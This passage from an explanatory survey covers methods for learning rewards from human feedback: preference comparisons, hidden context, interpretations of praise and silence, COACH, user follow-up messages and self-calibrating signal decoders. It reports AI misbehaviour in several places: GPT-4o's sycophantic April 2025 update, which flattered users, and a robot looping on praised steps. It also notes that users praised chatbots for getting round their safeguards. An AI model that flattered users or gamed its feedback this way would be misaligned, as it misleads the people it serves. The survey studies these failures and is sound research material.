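| (0, 0) | 22% | 22% | 35% | 22% |
| (2, −2) | 13% | 13% | 21% | 53% |

#### Why the loss can't be bowl-shaped

The loss in ordinary Bradley–Terry learning, −log of the probability of each recorded answer, is convex in the score difference. Any local minimum of a convex loss is also a global minimum, so a learner with a linear reward can find the best fit by steadily reducing the loss. Drago and colleagues prove that no sensible model of the four answers has a convex loss when there are two or more objectives.

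To see why, suppose pairs of clips are arranged along a line. At one end the first clip is far faster and noisier than the second, in the middle the two are identical, and at the other end the first is far slower and quieter. "Incomparable" must be the most likely answer at both ends, and "equally good" in the middle. Suppose the loss for every answer were convex along this line.

1. At each end, "incomparable" is the likeliest of four answers, so its probability stays above 25% and its loss levels off. A convex curve that levels off at both ends must be flat, so "incomparable" has the same probability everywhere. That probability is below 50%, because "equally good" beats it in the middle.
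2. "Equally good" must become less likely towards both ends. A convex loss that rises in this way keeps rising without limit, so the probability of "equally good" falls to zero.
3. At the ends, the answers "first" and "second" therefore share more than 50% between them. Each must stay below "incomparable", so neither can fall to zero. Their losses level off too, and must also be flat.
4. If three of the four probabilities are constant, so is the last. But "equally good" is zero at the ends and the most likely answer in the middle, which is a contradiction.

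A learner can therefore get stuck at a fit that is better than its neighbours but not the best. Drago and colleagues' error bound for such a fit includes a term proportional to the share of "incomparable" answers, and more data doesn't shrink that term. With two objectives, a longer search can find the best fit. The result matters less for neural networks, whose losses aren't convex in their weights anyway.

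Even the best fit may not reveal the objectives. With two objectives, the answers determine each one's scores, but not which objective is which or how strongly they conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives predict the same answers, and only the total of the objectives can be recovered. The designers also need to know how many objectives there are. The model assumes that "incomparable" means conflict, so if a parent presses that button because a clip is blurred, the robot learns a trade-off that doesn't exist. Drago and colleagues illustrate the theory in a small grid world, not with human annotators.

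### Standards the learner cannot see

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects an answer but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the time of day, the criterion an annotator has in mind, or which annotator is answering. They prove that fitting a Bradley–Terry model to pooled answers of this kind ranks the options by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons that an option wins.

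The result holds because, at the best-fitting scores, each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, so an option with more wins must have a higher score. The theorem assumes that there are unlimited answers, that every pair is compared equally often, and that each option has its own score.

Suppose the robot can put the glasses in the dishwasher, wash them by hand or leave them to soak. In 60% of answers, the annotator ranks the dishwasher first, hand washing second and soaking last. The other 40% come from annotators with delicate glasses, who rank hand washing first, soaking second and the dishwasher last.

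| Option | Against dishwasher | Against hand washing | Against soaking | Average share won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dishwasher | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Hand washing | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Soaking | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A robot trained on these answers will wash the glasses by hand, although 60% of people prefer the dishwasher to either alternative. The fitted scores are about 1.55 for hand washing, 1.24 for the dishwasher and 0 for soaking. These scores imply that 58% of people prefer hand washing to the dishwasher, but only 40% do. If the designers had not included soaking, the dishwasher would have had the higher score.

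The majority could also get the dishwasher ranked first by falsely claiming to prefer soaking to hand washing, because hand washing would then win only 40% of its comparisons.

Comparisons don't record how much people care, so hand washing may still be the better choice if the minority's glasses would break. Suppose half of a household gains 3 units of well-being from a change and half loses 1, for an average gain of 1. In another household, half gains 1 and half loses 3, for an average loss of 1. Both households split evenly when asked about the change, so no algorithm can tell from the comparisons which household benefits on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the learned ranking matches average well-being if hidden context affects every option like independent random error with the same distribution.

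### Learning a range of scores

If the designers can record the context, they can give it to the reward model. When they can't, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each option a range of scores. In one version, each option has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and

P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version learns a probability for each of ten possible scores. A wide range signals that hidden context affects people's opinions of the option.

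A cautious learner can then judge each option by a bad outcome instead of its mean. Suppose the dishwasher's score has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, while hand washing has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The formula predicts that 60% prefer the dishwasher. But 99% of the time, the dishwasher scores above −3.7 and hand washing scores above −0.7, so a cautious robot that compares these two thresholds washes by hand.

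Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on comparisons of chatbot responses, in which annotators had judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. Because the reward models could infer the criterion from the user's request, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data by the opposite criterion. They then checked how often each reward model scored a harmful response above a safe one on 187 requests designed to bypass a chatbot's safeguards.

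| Reward model | Prefers the harmful response | Agrees with people on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and deviation, judged by the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and deviation, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores, judged by the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten scores, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Both distributional models did worse than the standard one when judged by their mean scores, so the improvement came from caution. The models detected the mixture of criteria. In the version with a mean and deviation, the response itself explained 0.89 of the score variation for helpfulness data and 0.77 for harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the two combined. The researchers tested only the reward models and did not train a chatbot on them.

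Caution suits this test because an objection to a harmful response should usually decide the outcome. Applying the same caution everywhere would give a small minority nearly a veto. The formula also treats the two options' scores as independent, although the same person's standard determines both.

Bradley–Terry learning with a single score for all annotators can reverse a preference that every annotator shares, according to a 2024 proof by Ge and colleagues that Drago and colleagues report. This can happen when the reward model is too simple to score each option separately. The Borda theorem's assumptions rule it out, because an option that everyone prefers to another also has a higher Borda count. Instead of learning a single score, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2025) treat each group's preferences as a separate objective and learn a set of policies, none of which can be improved for one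 group without making another group worse off.

### Mistakes and disagreements

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also learns a range of scores for each response. A language model assigns a probability to each rating from 1 to 9. Training increases the probability that a rating drawn for the preferred response is higher than one drawn for the rejected response. Replacing this training objective with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss lowered the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter model by 1.1 to 2.1 percentage points.

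The paper argues that a distribution with two peaks can represent disagreement among annotators, but two peaks could equally come from labelling mistakes. Suppose 70% of labels favour response A over response B. The model can fit them by rating B at 5 and giving A a 70% chance of a 9 and a 30% chance of a 1. The fit is the same whether 30% of people dislike A or everyone likes A and 30% of the labels are wrong. The model would fit the labels just as well if A always got a 5 and B had the two peaks, so this pair alone doesn't show which response is controversial.

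Extra labels help on tasks with a right answer. In a second training method, people and AI systems label responses good, normal or bad, and the model learns to keep its ratings within 7–9, 4–6 or 1–3 respectively. This raised the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 66.1% to 67.3% on a benchmark of mostly checkable tasks, such as mathematics and programming, but lowered it from 75.6% to 74.8% on a broader one. The paper suggests that its coarse, mostly AI-generated labels were less reliable outside checkable tasks. When labels for a piece of role-play conflict, the difference may be a matter of taste rather than the mistake it probably would be on a mathematics problem.

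For matters of taste, designers could ask the same people the same question again. If the 30% are independent slips, two answers from one person will agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If they come from a minority with settled views, each person's two answers will always agree. This test requires a record of who gave each answer, which pooled comparisons lack. Repeating the question also can't detect a person who makes the same mistake every time, for example because of a false belief about what the robot did.

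## Praise, blame and silence from trainers with different habits

Most families will react while the robot works rather than sit down to compare clips. They will say "good" when it puts a glass in the dishwasher, "no" when it puts one in the sink, and often nothing at all. Silence means different things from different people. A grandparent who praises every correct move and overlooks mistakes is silent when the robot gets something wrong, while a parent who speaks up only to stop a mistake is silent when the robot is doing well.

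### Four habits

Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, asked volunteers to train a cartoon dog to chase rats out of a field. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of 12 points around the edge, the dog ran up, down, left or right, and the trainer could reward it, punish it or do nothing. The researchers then classified trainers by whether they responded to more than half of the dog's correct moves and more than half of its incorrect ones:

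| Habit | Responds to most correct moves | Responds to most incorrect moves | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Yes | Yes | 93 |
| Reward-focused | Yes | No | 125 |
| Punishment-focused | No | Yes | 6 |
| Inactive | No | No | 3 |

The 2014 paper presents these as numbers of people. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015), a longer account, reports them as numbers of training sessions, which 105 people completed in total.

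The mix depends on who the trainers are. Many of the volunteers came from dog-training communities, where rewarding good behaviour and ignoring bad behaviour is common. When the researchers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to teach the same task, 86% of 519 sessions were balanced and only 11% were reward-focused. Whether the learner looked like a dog or a robot made no significant difference.

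### What silence is worth

SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning), the first of Loftin and colleagues' two algorithms, describes a trainer with three numbers. The trainer misjudges a move with probability ε, stays silent after a move that seems correct with probability μ₊, and stays silent after a move that seems incorrect with probability μ₋. The chances of silence are then

P(silence | correct move) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

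P(silence | incorrect move) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

The ratio of the two gives the strength of the evidence. With an error rate of 10%, it works out as follows:

| Trainer | μ₊ | μ₋ | Silence after a correct move | Silence after an incorrect move | What silence is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only rewards | 0 | 1 | 10% | 90% | 9 to 1 against the move |
| Mostly rewards | 0.1 | 0.9 | 18% | 82% | 4.6 to 1 against |
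| Responds equally often to both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | Nothing |
| Only punishes | 1 | 0 | 90% | 10% | 9 to 1 for the move |

An error rate of 10% is realistic. Among the moves that got a response, the volunteers' average error rate was 8.5%, and in one of the Mechanical Turk studies it was 3.4%.

In this model, a trainer's habit changes only how silence should be interpreted. Praise is 9 to 1 evidence for a move whoever gives it, because the factor 1 − μ₊ appears in both probabilities and cancels. Blame is 9 to 1 evidence against a move for the same reason.

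SABL stores the probability that each action is right in a given situation, updates these probabilities after every move and takes the action most likely to be right. Suppose there are four places where the glasses might belong, all equally likely, and the robot tries the sink and gets no feedback. The probability that the sink is right rises from 25% to 75% if the trainer only punishes, but falls to 3.6% if the trainer only rewards.

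The model also treats each silence as independent evidence, which is a problem if the trainer leaves the room. Suppose a grandparent who only rewards is out of the kitchen half the time. Silence then follows 55% of correct moves and 95% of incorrect ones, so each silence counts against a move by only 1.7 to 1. But absences come in long stretches. If the grandparent praises the robot twice for using the dishwasher and then takes a phone call, nine more glasses put there in silence are enough to outweigh the praise, and the robot will start trying other places.

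### Learning the habit along with the task

SABL needs to know μ₊ and μ₋ in advance. Loftin and colleagues' second algorithm, I-SABL, infers them during training. It scores each possible action in each situation by

α × (times praised − times blamed) + β × (times met with silence)

and takes the action with the highest score. Up to a common factor, α is log((1 − ε)/ε), or 2.2 when ε is 0.1. The weight β is an average, over all the habits the trainer might have, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two chances of silence. It is close to −2.2 if the trainer almost certainly only rewards, so that silence counts as much as blame, and close to +2.2 if the trainer almost certainly only punishes.

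To find β, I-SABL has to guess which moves were correct, and to guess which moves were correct, it needs β. It therefore alternates:

1. It starts with a random guess at the right policy.
2. It weights every combination of μ₊ and μ₋ by how well it would explain all the feedback so far if that policy were right, and calculates β from the weighted combinations.
3. It uses the new β to choose the best-scoring action in every situation, which gives a new policy.
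4. It repeats the second and third steps until the policy stops changing.

Suppose repeated praise has taught a robot that plates go in the dishwasher. Earlier, the robot put several plates in the sink, and the trainer said nothing. Those silences followed mistakes, so they suggest that the trainer rewards correct actions but doesn't punish mistakes. β becomes negative, and if the robot puts a glass in the sink and the trainer is silent, that silence counts as evidence that glasses don't go there.

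Silence alone cannot show whether a move was correct or which habit the trainer has. A single unanswered move fits two explanations equally well: the move was correct and the trainer only punishes, or the move was incorrect and the trainer only rewards. I-SABL can distinguish between them because its designers specified which button means "good", information that some learners lack.

### Two studies with people, and one without

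Loftin and colleagues' first user study compared SABL with two learners that treated feedback as a number, +1 for a reward and −1 for a punishment, and chose the action with the highest average. One ignored silent moves, as the earlier method TAMER does, and the other counted them as zero. The dog learned a fully correct policy in 53% of SABL sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for the numeric learners.

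SABL assumed that every trainer responded equally often to correct and incorrect moves, so it learned nothing from silence, and interpreting silence can't explain this result. The result may be partly due to how the methods handle mistaken button presses. SABL counts only the last response to each move, so a trainer who hits the wrong button can correct it at once, while the numeric learners add up all the presses. Averages also ignore the amount of evidence, since a move rewarded once and a move rewarded ten times both score +1.

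The second study did test the value of silence, by comparing I-SABL with SABL. I-SABL learned a fully correct policy in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%. The two took about the same time to get half and then three-quarters of the situations right, and I-SABL was faster only after that. This late advantage would be expected, because I-SABL has to learn some of the answers before it can work out the trainer's habit.

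SABL did much worse here than in the first study, probably because the trainers were different. Nearly all of them had some experience training dogs, and about 75% of sessions began with a reward-focused habit, up from 44%. SABL therefore learned nothing from many of the dog's mistakes. The researchers didn't run the numeric learners in this study, so nobody knows how they would have compared with I-SABL.

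A simulation shows what happens when the learner is wrong about the trainer's habit. The learner had to work out which of 192 tasks in a grid world a simulated trainer was teaching. The table gives the average number of steps it needed:

| Simulated trainer | I-SABL | SABL, assuming balanced | SABL, assuming reward-focused | SABL, assuming punishment-focused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 44 | 47 | 67 | 66 |
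| Reward-focused | 69 | 153 | 65 | Usually failed |
| Punishment-focused | 76 | 191 | Usually failed | 51 |

A learner that ignored silence took more than twice as long but still learned the task. One that took silence as approval when the trainer meant it as criticism usually never learned it. I-SABL avoided both problems with little downside. However, the test favored I-SABL because the trainers behaved exactly as its model assumed, it was given their error rate, and it had only three trainer habits to choose from.

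### Telling people what silence will mean

Designers could try to avoid the inference by telling trainers how the robot will interpret silence. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) tested this with 26 people. They watched recorded games of Pac-Man, pressed one button for a correct move and another for a bad one, and stayed silent after about 30% of moves.

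A reinforcement learning program then played 1,000 games, learning from the game's own score and from these judgements. The researchers assumed that each judgement was right 70% of the time. If Δ is the number of times people praised a move minus the number of times they criticised it, the probability that the move is good is

0.7^Δ / (0.7^Δ + 0.3^Δ)

This gives 70% after one "correct", 84% after two, and 50% after none.

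Everyone first judged the games without being told anything about silence. Half of them then heard that Pac-Man would take silence to mean that it had made no mistake, and the other half that it would take silence to mean that it could have done better. They judged the same games again, in mirror image so that they wouldn't recognise them. The table shows the program's average score with each set of judgements:

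| Source of judgements | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| A program that knows one winning strategy | 444 | 372 |
| People, no instruction about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means "good" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means "could be better" | 459 | 410 |

Telling people that silence meant approval made their feedback less useful. But the program did best when it treated silence as approval, even with feedback from people who had been told that silence would count as criticism.

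Cederborg and colleagues suggest that people may naturally mean silence as approval, but they also point to a simpler explanation. The recorded games contained better moves than random play would, and calling every move good worked better than calling every move bad. If 70% of the recorded moves were good and silence meant nothing, a learner that treated silence as approval would still be right 70% of the time. SABL avoids this confusion by keeping the prior probability that a move is good separate from the evidence that silence adds. The Pac-Man result may not carry over to a beginner robot that gets most things wrong.

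Blame can also be too strict. The program in the second row of the table criticised any move that differed from its own strategy, even moves that would have won. People accepted several ways of winning, which is probably why their judgements were more useful.

### Trainers who aren't sure themselves

SABL and I-SABL assume that the trainer has one correct action in mind and that praise for any other action is an error. This assumption poorly fits someone adjusting a lamp, who may be happy with a brightness one step from the ideal and may be unable to tell the two apart.

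He, Chen and An (2020), in *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback*, let the chance of praise fall gradually with the distance *d* between the robot's action and the preferred one:

P(praise) = μ₊ × exp(−d²/2σ²)

The trainer is more likely to blame an action the further it is from the best one, and stays silent when giving neither praise nor blame. With μ₊ = 0.9 and σ = 1, the trainer praises the best brightness 90% of the time, a neighbouring one 55% of the time, and one two steps away 12% of the time. The algorithm, ABLUF, estimates the preferred action much as I-SABL does, averaging over how often the trainer responds. It then adjusts σ to match how quickly praise has fallen off with distance so far, and repeats both steps.

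In one study, 40 people taught a system which of a lamp's ten brightness levels they preferred for reading, watching videos and talking. They rated each level the system tried, and had a separate button for "no feedback" so that a lack of feedback couldn't be mistaken for a judgement. ABLUF needed an average of 6.0 steps to settle on a level for each activity, and I-SABL needed 8.2.

More surprisingly, people who chose the brightness directly needed 7.9 steps. They tended to overshoot, for example from much too bright to very dark, and had to compare similar levels before deciding. So asking people to react can be quicker than asking them what they want, even when the answer is a single number.

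ABLUF requires a measure of how close actions are to each other. Brightness levels have a natural order that provides one, unlike a choice between the dishwasher, the sink and the cupboard. In simulations, ABLUF still beat I-SABL when the trainers' response rates were random, as long as the best action got the most praise and the least blame.

### Praise for getting better

All these methods assume that a trainer's opinion of a move stays the same as the robot improves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, show that it doesn't. They asked people on Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square by the shortest route without walking on green squares. In the first two rounds the dog either walked across the green, took a safe but roundabout route, or took the best route. In the third round every dog took the roundabout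 route. People rated its first step on a scale from −50 to 50:

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Average rating of the same step |
|---|---|
| Walked across the green | +9.8 |
| Took the roundabout route | −18.3 |
| Took the best route | −10.8 |

People praised the step when it improved on bad behaviour and criticised it otherwise. A learner like SABL would treat the early praise as evidence that the roundabout route is correct, and it would take as much blame later to cancel that evidence.

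A robot that treats such feedback as a reward to maximise can also learn to repeat a praised step instead of finishing the task. Suppose a parent says "good" whenever the robot picks up a plate or puts one away, and says nothing when it sets a plate back on the table. With one plate left and a discount factor of 0.9, picking it up and putting it away earns 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. Picking it up and setting it back down forever earns 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + …, or about 5.3. MacGlashan and colleagues call such loops positive reward cycles and cite earlier experiments in which they led to unintended behaviour. To prevent this loop, the parent would have to balance every "good" with a "no".

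#### Feedback as a comparison with the robot's usual behaviour

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback resembles a quantity called the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the total reward the robot can expect from state *s* if it goes on behaving as it does now. Q(s, a) is the total it can expect if it first takes action *a* and then goes on as now. The advantage is therefore how much better an action is than the robot's usual behaviour. Suppose leaving a glass on the table is worth 0, putting it in the sink 5 and putting it in the dishwasher 10:

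| What the robot nearly always does | Advantage of the sink | Advantage of the dishwasher |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the glass on the table | +5 | +10 |
| Puts it in the sink | 0 | +5 |
| Puts it in the dishwasher | −5 | 0 |

A trainer praises a beginner robot for putting dishes in the sink, but criticizes it for the same action once it has learned to do better. The trainer also gradually stops praising the robot for using the dishwasher as this becomes a habit, which matches earlier observations that trainers give less feedback as training goes on.

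Their algorithm, COACH, changes the policy's parameters after each action by

learning rate × feedback × gradient of log π(a | s)

Praise makes the action more likely, blame makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, this is a standard reinforcement learning update, and the policy converges to a local optimum, which no small change can improve.

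The dog experiment supports the general idea better than it supports the formula. When a dog that has always taken the roundabout route takes it again, it does no better or worse than usual, so the advantage of its step is about zero. But people gave it an average of −18.3, the lowest of the three. They seem to have compared the dog with both its past behaviour and the best route.

MacGlashan and colleagues also used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, each in under two minutes. TAMER, which learns to predict the trainer's ratings and picks the action with the highest prediction, learned only the three simplest. In one test, the trainer gave TAMER many quick rewards for staying still near a ball, then later a single reward for the same thing. The single reward was smaller than the earlier total, so TAMER lowered its prediction and the robot drove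 off. With COACH, any reward for staying makes staying more likely. One of the researchers, who knew how COACH worked, did all the training in these tests.

COACH and I-SABL have opposite weaknesses. COACH learns nothing from the silence of a parent who speaks up only to stop a mistake. Once I-SABL has classified a trainer as reward-focused, it counts silence against a move, even if the trainer has gone quiet because the robot now gets it right. Loftin and colleagues report that some of their trainers changed their habits during training. One rewarded every success at first and later only some, and another began to punish mistakes once the dog had "learned" the task. The researchers left modeling such changes to future work.

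### Thumbs up for ChatGPT

A chatbot's users are trainers too, and there are far more of them. In April 2025, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, OpenAI updated the underlying model, GPT-4o, but withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models by reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as those for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes the thumbs data probably increased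 sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

Training can favour flattery even when no signal is badly wrong. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the main signal scores an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.5 and 0.8. Once the thumbs signal gets more than about 57% of the weight, the flattering answer has the higher total and training favours it.

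OpenAI's tests before the launch didn't stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of the ones it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users. Such trials are judged partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates. If people reward flattery, a model that learned to flatter from these ratings will also do well in a trial that uses them.

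The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the model was misbehaving and changed its system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI later promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when its metrics are good.

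The episode doesn't isolate the effect of thumbs data, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it didn't publish how it weighted the signals or a test with the thumbs signal removed.

### What people type next

A user's next message often shows what was wrong with an answer, which a thumbs-down doesn't. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for such feedback in two public collections of chatbot conversations, LMSYS and WildChat. It made up more than half of users' messages later in conversations. Most of it was negative, with users rephrasing the request, pointing out an error or asking for something missing.

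Praise was rare and sometimes misleading. In LMSYS, many of the requests that led to praise were attempts to get around the chatbot's safeguards, and users praised it for complying. A model trained to repeat whatever earned praise would learn to comply with such requests more often.

Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on complaints. They had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrite answers that users had complained about, using either the original request alone or the request and the complaint. They then trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, to give the rewritten answers to the original requests. They tested the models on MT-Bench, which consists of short questions, and WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests from real users. Higher scores are better on both.

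| Conversations | Model | MT-Bench, without complaint | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, without complaint | WildBench, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | Vicuna | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| LMSYS | Mistral | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildChat | Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildChat | Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints helped in three of four cases on the short questions and hurt in all four on the detailed requests. Liu and colleagues suggest that training a model to guess at unspoken wishes may make it follow explicit instructions less closely. They used GPT-4o-mini to find the complaints for their training data, and when they checked it against their own labels, only 61% of the messages it flagged as feedback were feedback.

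Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the feedback is useful and that the usual tests miss the benefit. They planted errors in good answers to 500 difficult questions, for example by reversing a condition in code, and asked models to improve the answers with or without a comment explaining the fix. The comment raised the share of errors fixed from 86% to 96% for a large model and from 43% to 78% for a small one. In a smaller test, telling the small model only that something was wrong, as a thumbs-down does, raised the share of errors it fixed from 49% to 60%.

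They then took the cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the error, and had a strong language model judge which revision was better without seeing the feedback. For the large model's revisions, the judge chose the corrected answer only 55% of the time. With complaints from real conversations, this fell to 34%. The judge tended to choose improvements in style, and it was worst at spotting the errors that models couldn't fix without help.

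This probably explains some of Liu and colleagues' disappointing results, since they also used language models as judges. But it doesn't explain all of them, because in one comparison their judge was given the complaint and still chose the answer written with access to it only 48% of the time.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues' results are also less certain for real conversations than for planted errors. On real complaints, feedback raised the share of issues resolved from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one. An issue counted as resolved if a language model judged that the revision did what the user had asked, which is easier to achieve when the revising model has read the request. Human checkers agreed with these judgments only slightly more often than chance, although they agreed closely with those on planted errors. The researchers didn't train any models on the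 feedback.

Feedback that applies only to the person who gave it may be a bigger problem for training than for revising a single answer. Someone might ask for a pasta recipe and then complain that it isn't vegan. A vegan recipe is the right revision for this person, but a model shouldn't learn to answer every request for pasta with one. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model sort real complaints, the model classified only 48% as ones that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. Liu and colleagues didn't separate these complaints from those that apply only to the person complaining.

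Two newer methods try to use follow-up messages more selectively. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) deals with assistants that take several steps, such as looking up an order and changing it, before the user replies. Its method, FACA, treats the reply as evidence about those steps, not as proof that they were right or wrong. It compares each reaction with those to a group of similar attempts and adds the resulting score to one for whether the whole task succeeded. If a user says thank you after every attempt, the thanks therefore give no attempt an advantage, much as praise for a settled habit fades in COACH's model.

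*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) works word by word. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets "yes" followed by an explanation, and complains. The method compares the probability that the model gives to each word of its answer with and without the complaint in view:

log P(word | request, complaint, earlier words) − log P(word | request, earlier words)

If the complaint lowers the probability of continuing after "yes" from 60% to 5%, the difference in log-probability is about −2.5, and training makes the explanation less likely. The probability of "yes" itself barely changes, so training has little effect on it. Nobody has to label the message as praise or blame, because the model's interpretation of it determines what changes. Even an accurate interpretation can reinforce the wrong behavior, as when a user thanks the model for getting around its safeguards.

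## Signals whose meaning the learner must discover

SABL and I-SABL have the meaning of the "good" button built in. But a family may prefer to train the robot with its own signals. A grandparent might comment in a dialect the designers didn't plan for, and someone who can't speak or move might have only brain activity to offer. The robot then needs to know what the signals mean to learn the task, but working out what they mean requires knowing the task.

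*An intriguing AI paradigm* (Grizou, 2019) describes a robot that learned which arrangement of cubes a user had in mind while also learning what the user's feedback meant. The user could choose any two words to judge each move aloud, such as "dog" for correct and "cat" for incorrect.

### Judging a task by the code it implies

*Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions* (Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues, 2014) sets out the general method. The learner has a list of possible tasks and can calculate the best action in every state for each task. After each action, the person sends a signal, which the sensors record as a list of numbers. Every signal means either "correct" or "incorrect", and the learner assumes the person uses the signals consistently.

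Each task on the list implies a label for every signal so far. If the glasses belong in the dishwasher, whatever sound the grandparent made when the robot used the sink must have meant "incorrect". The learner therefore doesn't have to search through all possible codes:

1. For each task, it labels a past signal "correct" if the robot's action was the best one for that task, and "incorrect" otherwise.
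2. It trains a separate classifier for each task, fitting one bell curve to the signals labelled "correct" and another to those labelled "incorrect".
3. It leaves out one signal, trains on the rest, and calculates how probable the missing signal is under that task. It repeats this for every signal.
4. It multiplies the probabilities together to get the task's score.

Leaving aside a correction for how often each classifier confuses its own labels, the score is

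score(task) = Πᵢ Σₗ p(eᵢ | l, all other signals) × p(l | sᵢ, aᵢ, task)

Here *eᵢ* is the signal that followed action *aᵢ* in state *sᵢ*, and *l* is its label. The last factor is 0.9 for the label the task implies and 0.1 for the other, because people sometimes misjudge a move.

Under the true task, the signals labelled "correct" resemble one another, so a held-out one is easy to predict. A wrong task mixes praise and blame under both labels, so the two bell curves overlap. Testing on held-out signals matters because a classifier can fit almost any labelling of its training data, including a wrong one, when it has only a few dozen brain recordings of 34 numbers each, as in the experiments.

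The learner accepts a task once its score is at least nine times that of every other task. It then carries out the task and treats that task's labels as correct for all past signals. The next task is much easier because the learner starts it with a working decoder.

### The T-shaped corridor

Grizou and colleagues illustrate the method with a robot in a corridor shaped like a T. The robot knows that the user wants it at one end of the top bar, but not which end. Suppose the goal is the left end, and the user says "dog" for correct and "cat" for incorrect:

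| Move | User says | Label if the goal is on the left | Label if the goal is on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, along the bar | Dog | Correct | Incorrect |
| Right, along the bar | Cat | Incorrect | Correct |
| Up the trunk | Dog | Correct | Correct |
| Down the trunk | Cat | Incorrect | Incorrect |

If the robot moves only left and right, the signals have consistent meanings under either goal. "Dog" could mean correct with the goal on the left, or incorrect with the goal on the right. This is the two-button problem again, and more moves along the bar won't solve it.

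If the robot moves only up and down, it learns the code, because both goals imply that "dog" means correct, but it learns nothing about the goal.

Moving in both the bar and the trunk lets the robot tell the two goals apart. If the goal is on the left, "dog" always means correct, but if it is on the right, "dog" would have to mean incorrect in the bar and correct in the trunk. If the robot makes all four moves equally often, each signal has a probability of about 0.9 under the left goal and 0.5 under the right one. Ten signals then favour the left goal by about 357 to 1.

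The same remedy works for the family's unlabelled remote control. Suppose the robot also puts a glass on the floor, which is wrong wherever the glasses belong, and people rarely press the left button in response. The left button must then mean "good", and the glasses belong in the dishwasher, since people usually pressed left when the robot put them there.

Here the learner can use the list of tasks to rule out an inversion. The mirror image of "go to the left end" is a task that rewards moving down the trunk and away from the left end, and that task isn't on the list.

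### Choosing moves that test the task and the code

A learner that knows what the signals mean can save time by trying actions that are correct for some of the possible tasks and wrong for others. In the T, it would move left and right forever, because those are the only moves whose correctness depends on the task.

Grizou and colleagues' planner instead looks for actions where the expected next signal differs between tasks. For a given state and action, it takes 20 past signals and calculates how probable each would be under each task, using that task's decoder. The action's uncertainty is the variance of these probabilities across tasks, with more weight on the likelier tasks, summed over the 20 signals.

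After a series of left and right moves, the expected word for another move left is "dog" under both goals, although "dog" has a different meaning under each. The variance between the predictions is low, so the planner avoids the move. A step down the trunk is wrong under both goals, but the expected word is "cat" under one and "dog" under the other, so the planner sends the robot there. After a series of up and down moves, the meanings of the words are clear, and the same calculation sends the robot to the bar.

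The planner treats this uncertainty as a reward and plans several steps ahead to reach the most informative places. Once a task passes the confidence threshold, the robot stops exploring and heads for the goal.

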